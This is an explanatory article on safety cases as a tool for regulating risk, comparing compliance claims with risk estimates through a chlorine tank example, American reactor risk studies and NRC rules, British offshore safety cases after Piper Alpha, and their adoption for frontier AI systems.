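# Safety cases for AI systems: estimating real risk or demonstrating compliance

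## What a safety case is and the two questions it can answer

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The firm that builds or runs the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant. A reviewer inside or outside the firm checks it, and a board or a regulator then decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had weakened confidence in fixed design rules. It has since spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars, and more recently to the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

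People read a safety case to learn how much risk remains or whether the firm did what a law, a standard or its own policy required. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the other, and the reason is easiest to see in something much simpler than an AI system.

### The parts, on a chlorine tank

Suppose a waterworks keeps liquefied chlorine, which escapes as a poisonous gas, in a steel pressure tank near a town. The safety case for the tank has a top claim, which everything else in the case must support. Smaller claims support it: the steel is sound, the relief valve works, and lorries cannot hit the tank. The argument explains why these smaller claims together make the top claim true. The evidence for them includes weld inspections, valve tests and a site plan. The case also needs a stated scope, since an argument about one tank holding one quantity of chlorine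 no longer applies if the waterworks installs a second tank. Many engineers draw this structure in goal structuring notation, a diagram format from the University of York that uses boxes and arrows to link each claim to its support.

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. For example, the inspector may have measured the wall where corrosion was least likely, or a builder may since have put up a crane that swings over the tank. Buhl and colleagues note that evidence rarely proves a claim outright and that defeaters can override it. They place the burden of proof on the writer and say reviewers should treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

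### Two top claims for one tank

The waterworks could choose either of these as its top claim:

- The tank meets BS5500, the British standard for welded pressure vessels.
- The yearly chance of a fatal release is below one in 100,000.

An inspector checking the compliance claim needs the text of the standard, the design calculations, certificates for the steel and the pressure test results, none of which involve the town. An analyst checking the risk claim needs to know how often tanks like this one fail, how large the leaks are, where the wind carries the gas, how far away the houses are and what dose is lethal.

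The failure rates for the start of that calculation come from *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2012), a handbook from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE inspectors use it for planning decisions about land near hazardous sites. The middle column below lists its normal rates for a chlorine tank, and the right-hand column gives the running total, starting with the worst release.

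| Release | Rate per million tank-years | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure | 2 | 2 |
| 50 mm hole | 5 | 7 |
| 25 mm hole | 5 | 12 |
| 13 mm hole | 10 | 22 |
| 6 mm hole | 40 | 62 |

These rates are for releases, not deaths, so whether the risk claim holds depends on which releases would kill someone in the town. The claim's limit of one in 100,000 a year equals 10 per million. If only a catastrophic failure or a 50 mm hole would kill anyone, fatal releases come to at most 7 per million a year and the claim is true. If the houses are so close that a 25 mm hole would always kill someone too, the figure is 12 per million and the claim is false. The tank may meet BS5500 in both cases. HSE tells its inspectors to use the catastrophic failure rate of 2 per million on the assumption that the vessel conforms to BS5500 or an equivalent standard. Building new houses by the fence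 could therefore make the risk claim false without any change to the tank.

Compliance is still one of several premises behind the risk claim, because the rate of 2 per million would not apply to a tank that missed the standard. But a compliance claim alone does not show that a tank that meets the standard is safe enough in its setting, so that step needs its own argument. Buhl and colleagues' definition requires a safety case to be about outcomes, and they do not count conformity with a standard or the use of state-of-the-art tests as outcomes. It matters a great deal whether actual safety cases meet this requirement, since a document can be called a safety case without meeting it.

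### Risk, estimates and bounds

Definitions of risk vary, and the Society for Risk Analysis' *SRA Glossary* (2020) says that agreement on a single set of definitions is not realistic. The most useful definition for safety cases is in Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Answering all three for one scenario gives a triplet ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩ of the scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the set of all these triplets.

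Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula "probability times consequence". An accident that kills one person every year and one that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years give the same product, but few people would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst. This gives a curve showing how likely the damage is to reach any given level. The running total in the table above is a crude version of this curve that uses the size of the hole as a proxy for harm.

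Any such curve involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance variation, which no amount of study removes. Even if engineers knew that the catastrophic failure rate was exactly 2 per million a year, they could not say whether this tank would burst next year. The second is lack of knowledge about the rate itself, which better data can narrow. It is reflected in the published figures that HSE lists beside its own, which range from 2 to 95 per million, though some are for pressure vessels in general. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished the two by using "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a state of confidence. An analyst can then be, say, 90 per cent confident that damage of a given size occurs no more often than a given frequency.

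A statement of that form is a risk bound, meaning that the risk is no higher than a stated level and may be far lower. A risk estimate goes further by giving a likelihood and a severity, with the uncertainty around them, and later events could show it to be too high as well as too low. The waterworks' risk claim is a bound. An analyst who put the figure at 7 per million a year, with a range, would be giving an estimate. Qualitative assessments generally produce only adjectives, as Paté-Cornell (2025) notes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. Adjectives are weaker than either a bound or an estimate, because it is hard to see what event would refute the word "small".

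HSE's entry for tanks of liquefied petroleum gas shows how an upper bound on a failure rate depends on the confidence required. An industry survey in 1983 found 280,000 tank-years in Britain without a catastrophic failure, from which HSE derived a rate below 2.5 per million a year. A clean record can only make high rates implausible. At a true rate of 2.5 per million, a survey of that size would find 0.7 failures on average, and would find none about half the time (e^−0.7 ≈ 0.5). At the customary 95 per cent confidence, the survey rules out only rates above about 11 per million (3 ÷ 280,000). The upper bound can therefore fall below or above the one-in-100,000 line, depending on the confidence required. HSE also had to judge whether the record applied to the tanks it was assessing. It kept its figure of 2 per million even after a longer clean record gave a rate of 0.94 per million, partly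 because 95 per cent of the tanks held less than a tonne and larger ones might behave differently.

Critics of an early American reactor study complained that no finite list of accidents could cover the infinite possibilities. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the analyst should add a category called "other" for scenarios nobody has thought of, and give it a probability like the rest, using the fact that nothing in it has happened so far. This is sound, but how much that fact limits the probability depends on the length of the record. Hundreds of thousands of tank-years limit it a good deal, but two years' experience with a new technology hardly limits it at all.

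### Kinds of regulation, and ALARP

How far a firm has to answer the three questions depends on the regulations it works under. Prescriptive regulation specifies the measures a firm must take, such as using steel of a certain thickness, fitting a particular relief valve, or carrying out inspections at set intervals. Goal-setting regulation states the goal in general terms and leaves the firm to show how it meets it. Safety cases suit goal-setting regulation because the regulator needs a document in which the firm explains how it meets the goal.

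The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defined two further kinds in its white paper *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999). A performance-based requirement sets measurable or calculable outcomes and gives the licensee more freedom in how to achieve them. Inspectors who follow this approach focus more on whether a pump can do its job than on whether the technician had the right training. The NRC also requires that failure to meet the criterion not in itself create an immediate safety concern. "No deaths in the town" would therefore be a poor criterion for the chlorine tank, and "the relief valve opens at the set pressure" would be a better one. The NRC accepts that regulators can base such criteria on engineering analysis and past performance, without calculating risk. A firm that meets a performance criterion has therefore shown compliance, but not how much risk remains.

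The NRC defines risk-informed regulation as an approach in which regulators consider the results of risk assessments together with other factors, such as safety margins and layers of backup protection. The assessment is often a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the frequency of an accident from the frequencies of initiating events and equipment failures. The white paper uses Kaplan and Garrick's three questions and notes that the older, deterministic rules explicitly addressed only two of them. Those rules named the accidents to guard against and required systems to prevent them or limit the damage, but did not quantify how likely the accidents were. The NRC also declined to endorse "risk-based" decisions, which rest on the calculated numbers alone, citing the uncertainties in PRA, including doubts about completeness, which is the problem of the "other" category.

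British law requires firms to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means until further cuts would cost grossly more than they gain. The test goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, and it favours safety, since a firm must still take a measure whose cost only slightly exceeds its benefit. ALARP doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so two tanks can both satisfy it while one carries ten times the risk of the other, if the more dangerous tank is very expensive to improve. Regulators therefore often combine it with fixed limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and regulators seldom ask for further cuts to a risk below the lower limit. Between the two, the firm has to show that it has done all that is reasonably practicable.

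### How safety cases came to AI

By 2024 several AI developers had published safety frameworks, company-wide policies in which they name dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards once a model reaches them. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that year that two of these developers had included safety cases, or something similar, in their plans for more capable models. Anthropic had sketched "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind had made a safety case tested by hired attackers one of its levels of protection.

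Buhl and colleagues set out the reasoning for safety cases in October 2024. Frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, change quickly and nobody understands their inner workings well, so a regulator who wrote detailed rules would probably write poor ones and struggle to replace them. The developers hold most of the expertise, so it seemed sensible to let them choose their methods and require them to argue that the result was safe enough. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that review depends on the reviewer's judgement, that outsiders may never see the full document, that critics in other industries complain of false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

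Buhl and colleagues drew up a sample safety case. Its objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. It uses an inability argument, which is that the model lacks the capability to cause such harm. They did not claim that the sample would be adequate, and they expected early safety cases to use capability thresholds as a stand-in for direct measures of risk. Whether arguments of this kind can replace numerical risk models is still in dispute. But they are clear that a developer who shows only that it followed its own framework has not yet made a safety case. The developer must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. The BS5500 example lacked the same step, from meeting the standard to showing that the risk to the town was acceptable.

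### Four questions for any safety case

A reader should find the top claim, the one sentence that the rest of the document supports, and check whether it is about harm, a stand-in for harm such as a capability threshold, or compliance with a rule.

Regulators usually set the acceptable level of risk where the law requires a safety case. A developer can also choose its own level, and an honest safety case may then show only that the system meets a lenient threshold. Buhl and colleagues advise reviewers to assess the developer's choice of level along with the argument.

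In nuclear power, offshore oil and rail, an operator may need a regulator to accept its safety case before it can get a licence. A company's own review team can also reject a case, but its objections may go to the same managers who want the product released.

Buhl and colleagues want developers to keep taking measurements after release and compare them with the safety case, for instance by checking whether a safeguard stops as many harmful requests as the case assumed. This comparison is much harder for rare disasters. If a tank has gone fifty years without a fatal release, that fits a rate of 2 per million a year, but it fits a rate of 2 per thousand nearly as well, because even at the higher rate a tank would go fifty years without one about nine times in ten. The operator can't tell which rate is right from its own tank's record. Someone has to pool the records of many tanks, including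 near misses, and have the authority to reopen a safety case when the records contradict it.

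## American reactors: from calculated risk to risk-informed rules

In the 1950s, there were no records from which to estimate the risk of a large nuclear power station, as there are for chlorine tanks. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 study for Congress found that a sudden loss of cooling water, followed by failure of the emergency cooling and the containment building, could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts on how likely such an accident was. It settled on about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

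In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probability properly. Sixty people spent three years and about $4 million on the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call by its report number, WASH-1400. The official aim was to estimate the risk to the public realistically. According to the NRC's short history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), some AEC officials also wanted the calculation to prove that reactors were safe.

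### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down because the radioactive fragments in its fuel keep decaying. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, and Rasmussen's team concluded that only melting could release large amounts of radioactivity. They studied two kinds of events that could lead to melting. A broken pipe can drain the cooling water, or a "transient", such as a power cut, can force the reactor to shut down and depend on its other cooling systems.

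An event tree follows an accident forward in time. For a broken pipe, the engineer asks whether electric power is available, the emergency cooling works, the sprays wash radioactivity out of the air, and the containment building holds. These four yes-or-no questions give 16 paths. The frequency of a path is the frequency of the pipe break multiplied by the probability of each failure along it.

A fault tree supplies those probabilities by working backwards from a failure to its causes. The safety systems lose power if either their alternating current or their direct current fails, so the engineer adds the two probabilities. If each is one in 1,000, the total is about two in 1,000. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the station's diesel generators are both down, so the engineer multiplies those probabilities. The tree continues down to relays, valves and human errors, for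 which failure data exist. A typical tree in the study had about 300 basic causes and 30,000 combinations of them that would disable the system. Both kinds of diagram came from military and space engineering, and researchers have since tried to adapt them to the misuse of AI.

The data was the weak point, because a few hundred reactor-years of operation were too few to estimate most of the failure rates. The team therefore used data from coal-fired power stations and chemical plants as well. They gave most rates an uncertainty range spanning a factor of 10 or 100, then used a computer to sample from these ranges and calculate the resulting uncertainty for each system.

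### A power cut, worked through

One of the more important accidents for the pressurised-water reactor in the study began with a loss of power from the grid. Experience showed that this happened about once in five years, or 0.2 times a year. The reactor would shut down and its normal cooling would stop. Auxiliary pumps then had to feed water to the steam generators to carry off the heat, and these failed 1.5 times in 10,000 attempts. Even then the operators could restart the normal cooling if grid power returned within about an hour, which it failed to do one time in five. Rasmussen's team multiplied the three numbers:

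0.2 per year × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 per year

That is six core melts per million reactor-years from this sequence.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one takes account of everything that has already gone wrong. The middle number must therefore be the chance that the auxiliary pumps fail when the grid is down. When the grid is working, they fail only 0.4 times in 10,000, and using that figure would give 1.6 per million, nearly four times too low. Some of the pumps are electric and run on the diesel generators once the grid is down. At this plant one diesel served two reactors and could supply only one of them in an emergency. Losing the grid therefore both started the accident and made the pumps more likely to fail.

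The error can be far larger than a factor of four. In the broken-pipe tree, a complete loss of power stops the emergency cooling and the sprays, and the molten core then breaks through the containment. If an engineer treated the loss of cooling, the loss of sprays and the containment breach as independent failures, each with a chance of one in 100, the answer would be a million times too low.

Another example was a pair of valves in series between the high-pressure reactor and a low-pressure pipe that would burst if both failed. The tests then in use would not reveal the failure of one valve, so a plant might run for years relying on the other. The team estimated the frequency of this accident at four per million reactor-years, and it dominated the probability of the larger releases from this type of reactor. Testing the valves separately every month would have cut that frequency about twentyfold,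 a finding that was useful even if the estimate of four per million was inaccurate.

The study added up all the sequences and estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Most of these accidents would kill nobody outside the plant. The worst accident in the study would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year. The team told readers who distrusted such a small number that it was the product of five ordinary probabilities. In a typical sequence, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, a safety system fails one time in 100, the containment fails in a particular way one time in 10, and the weather and the number of people downwind together contribute one in 1,000. Even if the safety system always failed, the probability would rise only a hundredfold.

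This is a fair defence against an error in one factor, but it does not help if a whole path is missing or if two factors share a cause that nobody noticed. The team searched at length for shared causes and admitted that they could not prove their list of accidents was complete. They left out sabotage, and they expected earthquakes, floods and tidal waves to add little to the risk.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

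Most people who heard of the study knew only its executive summary. The summary put a person's yearly chance of dying in an accident at any of 100 reactors at one in 5 billion, and compared the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people with that of a meteor doing so. These figures covered only deaths soon after the accident. Later, it estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance would cause 170 cancer deaths a year, most of them over a few decades, for a total of several thousand.

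After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group published its findings in September 1978 in the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). It praised event trees and fault trees as the best tools available, given adequate data. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the error bounds were greatly understated, because data were thin, shared causes were hard to quantify and some of the statistics were questionable. It also thought the executive summary described the study poorly, and found that the study team had evaded some sound criticisms of the draft. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the study's findings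 might be right but there was no way to measure whether they were.

The industry answered that the study had exaggerated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report from the contractor Science Applications, argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which concedes most of what Lewis had said about uncertainty. The Electric Power Research Institute, the power companies' research body, thought the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so, according to *WASH-1400* (1981).

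Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress the Commission's response on 18 January 1979. The Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. The staff could use the probabilities to compare two designs or to rank accidents by importance, but not as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. This distinction makes sense because if an uncertain failure rate affects two designs equally, the error largely cancels when an engineer compares them but remains in each design's total.

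Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater. A relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity reached the public.

The accident supported part of the study. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks contributed most to core melts in pressurised-water reactors, at about 20 per million reactor-years. Large pipe breaks, which had preoccupied designers, contributed about three. A stuck valve has much the same effect as a small leak. The team had also expected most core melts to do little harm outside the plant.

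The likelihood estimate held up less well. American power reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years by then. At the estimated rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2.5 per cent. The team allowed for an error of a factor of five in its accident probabilities, but even at five times the estimated rate the chance was only about 12 per cent. A single accident cannot show that the estimate was wrong, but it fits wider error bars better than the published ones.

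Human error was one possible source of the missing uncertainty. The team included it, and in some circumstances estimated a one-in-100 chance that an operator would fail to open a valve, compared with a one-in-10,000 chance that the valve itself would fail. At Three Mile Island, however, the operators turned down a system that was working. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, has complained that plant risk assessments assume that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

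### How the numbers entered regulation

The Commission adopted safety goals in a 1986 policy statement. For someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. The Reactor Safety Study reported one accidental death a year for every 1,600 Americans, which makes the limit about one in 1.6 million a year. A similar goal limits cancer deaths among people living within ten miles.

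Checking a plant against these goals requires modelling the weather, the population and the effects of radiation as well as the reactor. In 1990 the NRC therefore accepted a simpler benchmark, that core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, or 100 times per million. This is an indirect measure of harm, since a core can melt without hurting anyone outside the plant. Meanwhile, the NRC was replacing the 1975 estimates with a new study of five plants. Because it meant to base policy on the results, it asked for a peer review of the 1989 draft. Lewis had found the peer review of Rasmussen's study inadequate.

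Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, uses calculated risk to judge changes that a plant's owner wants to make. The Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, uses it to grade faults that inspectors find. The boundaries are the same:

| Increase in core damage per million reactor-years | Change the owner proposes | Fault inspectors find |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Very small, normally acceptable | Green |
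| 1 to 10 | Acceptable if the plant's total is below 100 | White |
| 10 to 100 | Not normally acceptable | Yellow |
| Above 100 | Not normally acceptable | Red |

Suppose the owner of the plant with the shared diesel wants to overhaul its generators while the reactor is running. A diesel will be out of service more often, so an analyst estimates that the auxiliary pumps will fail 2 times in 10,000 during a power cut instead of 1.5. The estimate for the sequence rises by 2 per million, to 0.2 × 0.0002 × 0.2, or 8 per million. In the 1975 study, the total for this type of reactor was about 60 per million, so the new total is about 62. The increase falls in the second row and the total is under 100, so the change passes this test. If the pumps would fail 4.5 times in 10,000, the increase would be 12 per million and the NRC would normally refuse the change.

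The guide's limits on large early releases of radioactivity are ten times lower than its limits on core melts. If a third of the extra core melts led to such a release, roughly the share estimated in 1975 for large releases in this sequence, the increase would be about 0.7 per million. That is between the lower limit of 0.1 and the upper limit of 1, so the owner would also have to show that the plant's total for large early releases was below 10 per million. Many small increases can add up to a big one, so under the guide the NRC's staff should also consider earlier changes.

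Suppose inspectors discover that poor maintenance made the same pumps ten times less reliable for three months. During that time, the frequency of the sequence was 60 per million a year instead of 6. Because the problem lasted a quarter of a year, the added risk is a quarter of the difference, or 13.5 per million, which makes the finding yellow. A yellow finding brings more inspections, which cost the owner money and damage its reputation.

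A modest change in one assumption can determine whether the owner receives them. If the fault had lasted two months, the increase would have been 9 per million and the finding would have been white. The 1975 failure rates were uncertain by much more than that, and although today's data are better, an owner still has good reason to argue over the inputs. When a calculated risk decides which rules apply, the people who supply the calculation have an interest in the result, much as they would with any compliance test.

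### Why "risk-informed"

This is one reason the NRC considers calculated risk in its decisions but doesn't rely on it alone. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the risk calculation is one of five tests. The change must also comply with existing regulations, unless the owner has asked for an exemption, and it must preserve safety margins and defence in depth. After the change, the owner must monitor its effects.

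Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that safety does not depend on any one of them. The fuel's metal cladding, the reactor vessel and the containment building each hold back radioactivity. Fixed rules also require safety systems to work even if any single active component, such as a pump, fails, however reliable engineers believe it is.

An owner might calculate that core damage is so rare that a containment building adds almost nothing to safety. The NRC would still require the building, because the calculation could be wrong. Three Mile Island supports this policy. The core melted far sooner than the 1975 estimate suggested, and the containment worked even though no one knew the true frequency of core damage.

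Fixed requirements have their own weakness, because someone has to choose which accidents they guard against. Regulators had concentrated on the largest pipe breaks, but a probabilistic study showed that small leaks and power cuts mattered more. A plant could meet every rule about large breaks and still depend on a pair of valves that nobody tested separately. There is therefore a strong case for using both fixed rules and probabilistic calculations. The calculations can reveal where the rules have gaps or are too strict, and the rules still offer some protection against accidents that the calculations left out.

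### Predictions and the operating record

American commercial reactors have now run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years, and one large power reactor, at Three Mile Island, has suffered a core melt. (Fermi 1, a small experimental breeder reactor near Detroit, melted some of its fuel in 1966, but Rasmussen's team did not study that type.) One melt in 5,000 reactor-years is four times the 1975 estimate and twice the benchmark. But with only one event, the 95 per cent range runs from about one melt in 200,000 reactor-years to one in 900, which includes both the 1975 estimate of one in 20,000 and a rate 20 times higher. The American record alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a plant that meets the benchmark from one with a melt rate several times higher.

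Worldwide, power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by early 2011, and two large cores had been destroyed, at Three Mile Island and, in 1986, at Chernobyl. That is a rate of about one per 7,000 reactor-years. Then an earthquake cut the grid connection to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its diesel generators. Three cores melted, which raised the total to five and the rate to about one per 2,900 reactor-years.

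How badly this reflects on the 1975 figure depends on whether one counts melts or accidents. At one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, 14,500 reactor-years should produce 0.7 melts. If the five melts had been independent, the chance of at least that many would have been about one in 1,000. But the Fukushima tsunami caused three of them, so it is more reasonable to count three accidents, and the chance of at least three is about 4 per cent. Fukushima was another case of a shared cause. The grid and the diesels are separate terms in a fault tree, but the same natural disaster disabled both at several reactors at once. Rasmussen's team had expected external events of this kind to contribute little to the risk.

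Many engineers object to pooling these accidents. They are right about Chernobyl, a Soviet design with a dangerous instability and no Western-style containment, because nobody intended the American estimates to apply to it. They also argue that Fukushima's sea wall was too low for its coast, which is little evidence about the risk of a reactor in Illinois. This is less convincing, because Fukushima's boiling-water reactors were an American design, and a critic could fairly ask whether owners would have called the site exceptional before the tsunami. Excluding accidents because the plant turned out to be unusual would also make any safety record look good.

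Rasmussen's team made a better argument for caution. They warned against multiplying their figure by the 1,000 reactors then expected by 2000, because technologies usually become safer with experience. Owners changed their plants after each of these accidents, so a rate that covers the past 60 years may overstate today's risk. There have been too few core melts to compare one decade with another, so the record cannot show how much the risk has changed.

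### Learning from near misses

Lewis's group had urged the NRC to pay more attention to what went wrong in operating plants, and in 1979 the agency started the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts take a real event, enter the failures that occurred into a model of the plant, and calculate the probability that the event would have damaged the core.

At the plant with the shared diesel, a loss of grid power would lead to a melt if the auxiliary pumps also failed, a chance of 0.00015, and power was not restored in time, a chance of 0.2. Multiplying the two gives 30 in a million. The programme's threshold is one in a million, so the analysts would count the event as a precursor. If the pumps had failed too, the chance of a melt would be one in five. The programme calls an event significant if the chance of core damage is at least one in 1,000. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse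 plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The analysts put the chance of core damage at about six in 1,000.

Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives a rate that doesn't depend only on completed accidents. The programme's first report, in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and estimated a few cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, dozens of times the 1975 figure. Three Mile Island raised the estimate considerably, and industry reviewers thought it much too high. Even so, the programme supplies evidence every year, although decades may pass without a core melting.

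Precursors are only a partly independent check, because the failures are real but the probability of the remaining steps comes from a plant model. If the model lacks a path to core damage, an event on that path will look harmless. The programme is best at finding initiating events and equipment failures that happen more often than the models assume. A flood higher than anyone has planned for may have no precursor.

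### The 2026 rule for new reactors

A new licensing rule will make engineers apply these methods to reactors with much less operating history. The older rules dealt mainly with reactors cooled by ordinary water, so in the 2019 Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, Congress told the NRC to write a framework that did not presuppose one technology. The NRC finished the new rule, Part 53 of its regulations, in March 2026, more than a year before its deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). NRC (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 29 April, as risk-informed, performance-based and technology-inclusive.

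Part 53 is optional, and applicants can still use Parts 50 and 52, which Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes as more prescriptive. Supporters hope the new route will be faster and cheaper. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) notes that only two reactors approved under the 1989 licensing process have reached commercial operation.

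Giving designers more freedom makes the quality of the risk assessment more important, but new designs are where assessments have the least evidence to draw on. Rasmussen's team noted that fault trees are most accurate when the failure rates come from systems identical to the one under study. For a reactor cooled by liquid sodium or molten salt, engineers have some experimental plants and a good deal of laboratory work, but far less operating experience than for water-cooled reactors. That experience will accumulate slowly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new design damages its core less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, its owners would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, whereas all the world's power reactors together have so far run for roughly 20,000.

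## British safety cases with and without an independent regulator: Piper Alpha and Nimrod

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since 1993, and its Ministry of Defence (MOD) introduced them for military aircraft in 2002. An offshore operator has to persuade the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which has no stake in oil production. The MOD flew the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, and also commissioned, paid for and approved its safety case. In 2006, a fire on a Nimrod killed 14 people. The safety case had listed the hazard, but nobody had finished assessing it.

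### What inspectors missed on Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil platform owned by a group led by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988 the night shift started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its relief valve. Gas condensate escaped and exploded, and the fire burst the pipelines connecting the platform to its neighbours. The disaster killed 167 people, many of them from smoke in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for rescue.

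Inspectors from the Department of Energy had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and June 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety", as Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported. The department had too few inspectors and gave them poor guidance, but Cullen doubted whether inspections of this type could ever show how well an operator managed safety. An inspector can see whether a valve is in place that day, but it is much harder to sample the permits and handovers that should tell the night shift that the day shift has removed it. The inspections had found some faults, including some that led to a successful prosecution of Occidental, according to the energy secretary's statement in Hansard (1990).

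Occidental's managers had not looked systematically for hazards either. Cullen recalled years later, in a speech reported by the trade news site Energy Voice, that they had rejected underwater isolation valves and fireproofing for the steel structure as impractical. They relied instead on shutdown valves and a water-spray system, and the first explosion wrecked both.

The Department of Energy was responsible for production as well as safety, which some saw as a conflict of interest. Cullen recommended a single safety regulator, with a division of HSE devoted to offshore work. Barrell (1992), the head of that division, reports that the government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. The central one was that every installation should have a safety case.

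### What an operator has to show

The regulations took effect in May 1993. Operators had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, assess the risks, and show that they had an adequate safety management system and had reduced the risks, or would reduce them, to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). After a transitional period that ended in November 1995, no installation could legally operate unless HSE had accepted its safety case, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

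The deaths in the accommodation block led to a requirement for a temporary refuge, where people can shelter and organise an evacuation. Mansfield (1992) describes the refuge as a distinct part of the offshore safety case, alongside a quantified risk analysis. The operator must estimate how often an accident would make the refuge unusable before people could leave, and HSE expected this to happen no more than about once in 1,000 years.

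Suppose a platform has a large gas leak once in 20 years, one leak in ten ignites, the wind carries the smoke to the refuge one time in five, and the dampers that should seal the refuge's air vents fail one time in 20. Multiplying these gives 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one loss of the refuge in 20,000 years. But an explosion can also damage the dampers, as the one on Piper Alpha damaged the sprays. If the dampers fail half the time after an explosion, the refuge is lost once in 2,000 years, and this sequence alone reaches half of HSE's limit.

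Someone therefore has to check that equipment such as the dampers works as the safety case assumes. When HSE wrote its evaluation, Britain was replacing a system of certificates with independent verification. Under the new system, the operator appoints a competent person who has had no responsibility for the equipment to examine the parts that safety depends on.

### ALARP on a platform

HSE generally treats a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of death as the highest risk a worker should bear. In its evaluation, it compared the operators' estimates for 13 installations before and after planned repairs. Seven started above that level and only one remained above it afterwards, a normally unmanned platform at 5.2 in 1,000. HSE defined these figures for a person who is always present, so the risk was lower for crews who visited only for maintenance.

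A risk below one in 1,000 can still be too high under ALARP. One steel platform from 1978 had 155 people on board at a time. HSE doubled this to 310 to include the crew on leave, then multiplied by the estimated risk of 3.9 in 1,000 to get 1.2 expected deaths a year. The planned work would cut the risk to 0.83 in 1,000, or 0.26 expected deaths a year.

Suppose fireproofing more of the steel would prevent 0.05 deaths a year for 20 years, or one death in total. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million and considers a cost grossly disproportionate when it exceeds six times the benefit, it must be willing to spend up to £12 million. It would have to do the work if it cost £8 million. If its analyst estimated that severe fires were half as frequent, the limit would fall to £6 million and the operator could lawfully leave the steel bare.

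Under ALARP, the operator has a reason to argue for the lower fire frequency, as American reactor owners do under the colour bands. This is still better than what happened on Piper Alpha, because the operator has to write the calculation down and HSE can challenge it.

### What HSE's assessors changed

The operators of all 216 existing installations submitted safety cases by the November 1993 deadline. By March 1995 HSE had accepted 89 and sent 588 notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample of the notes, about 45 per cent concerned engineering, 40 per cent hazard analysis and risk assessment, and the rest management systems.

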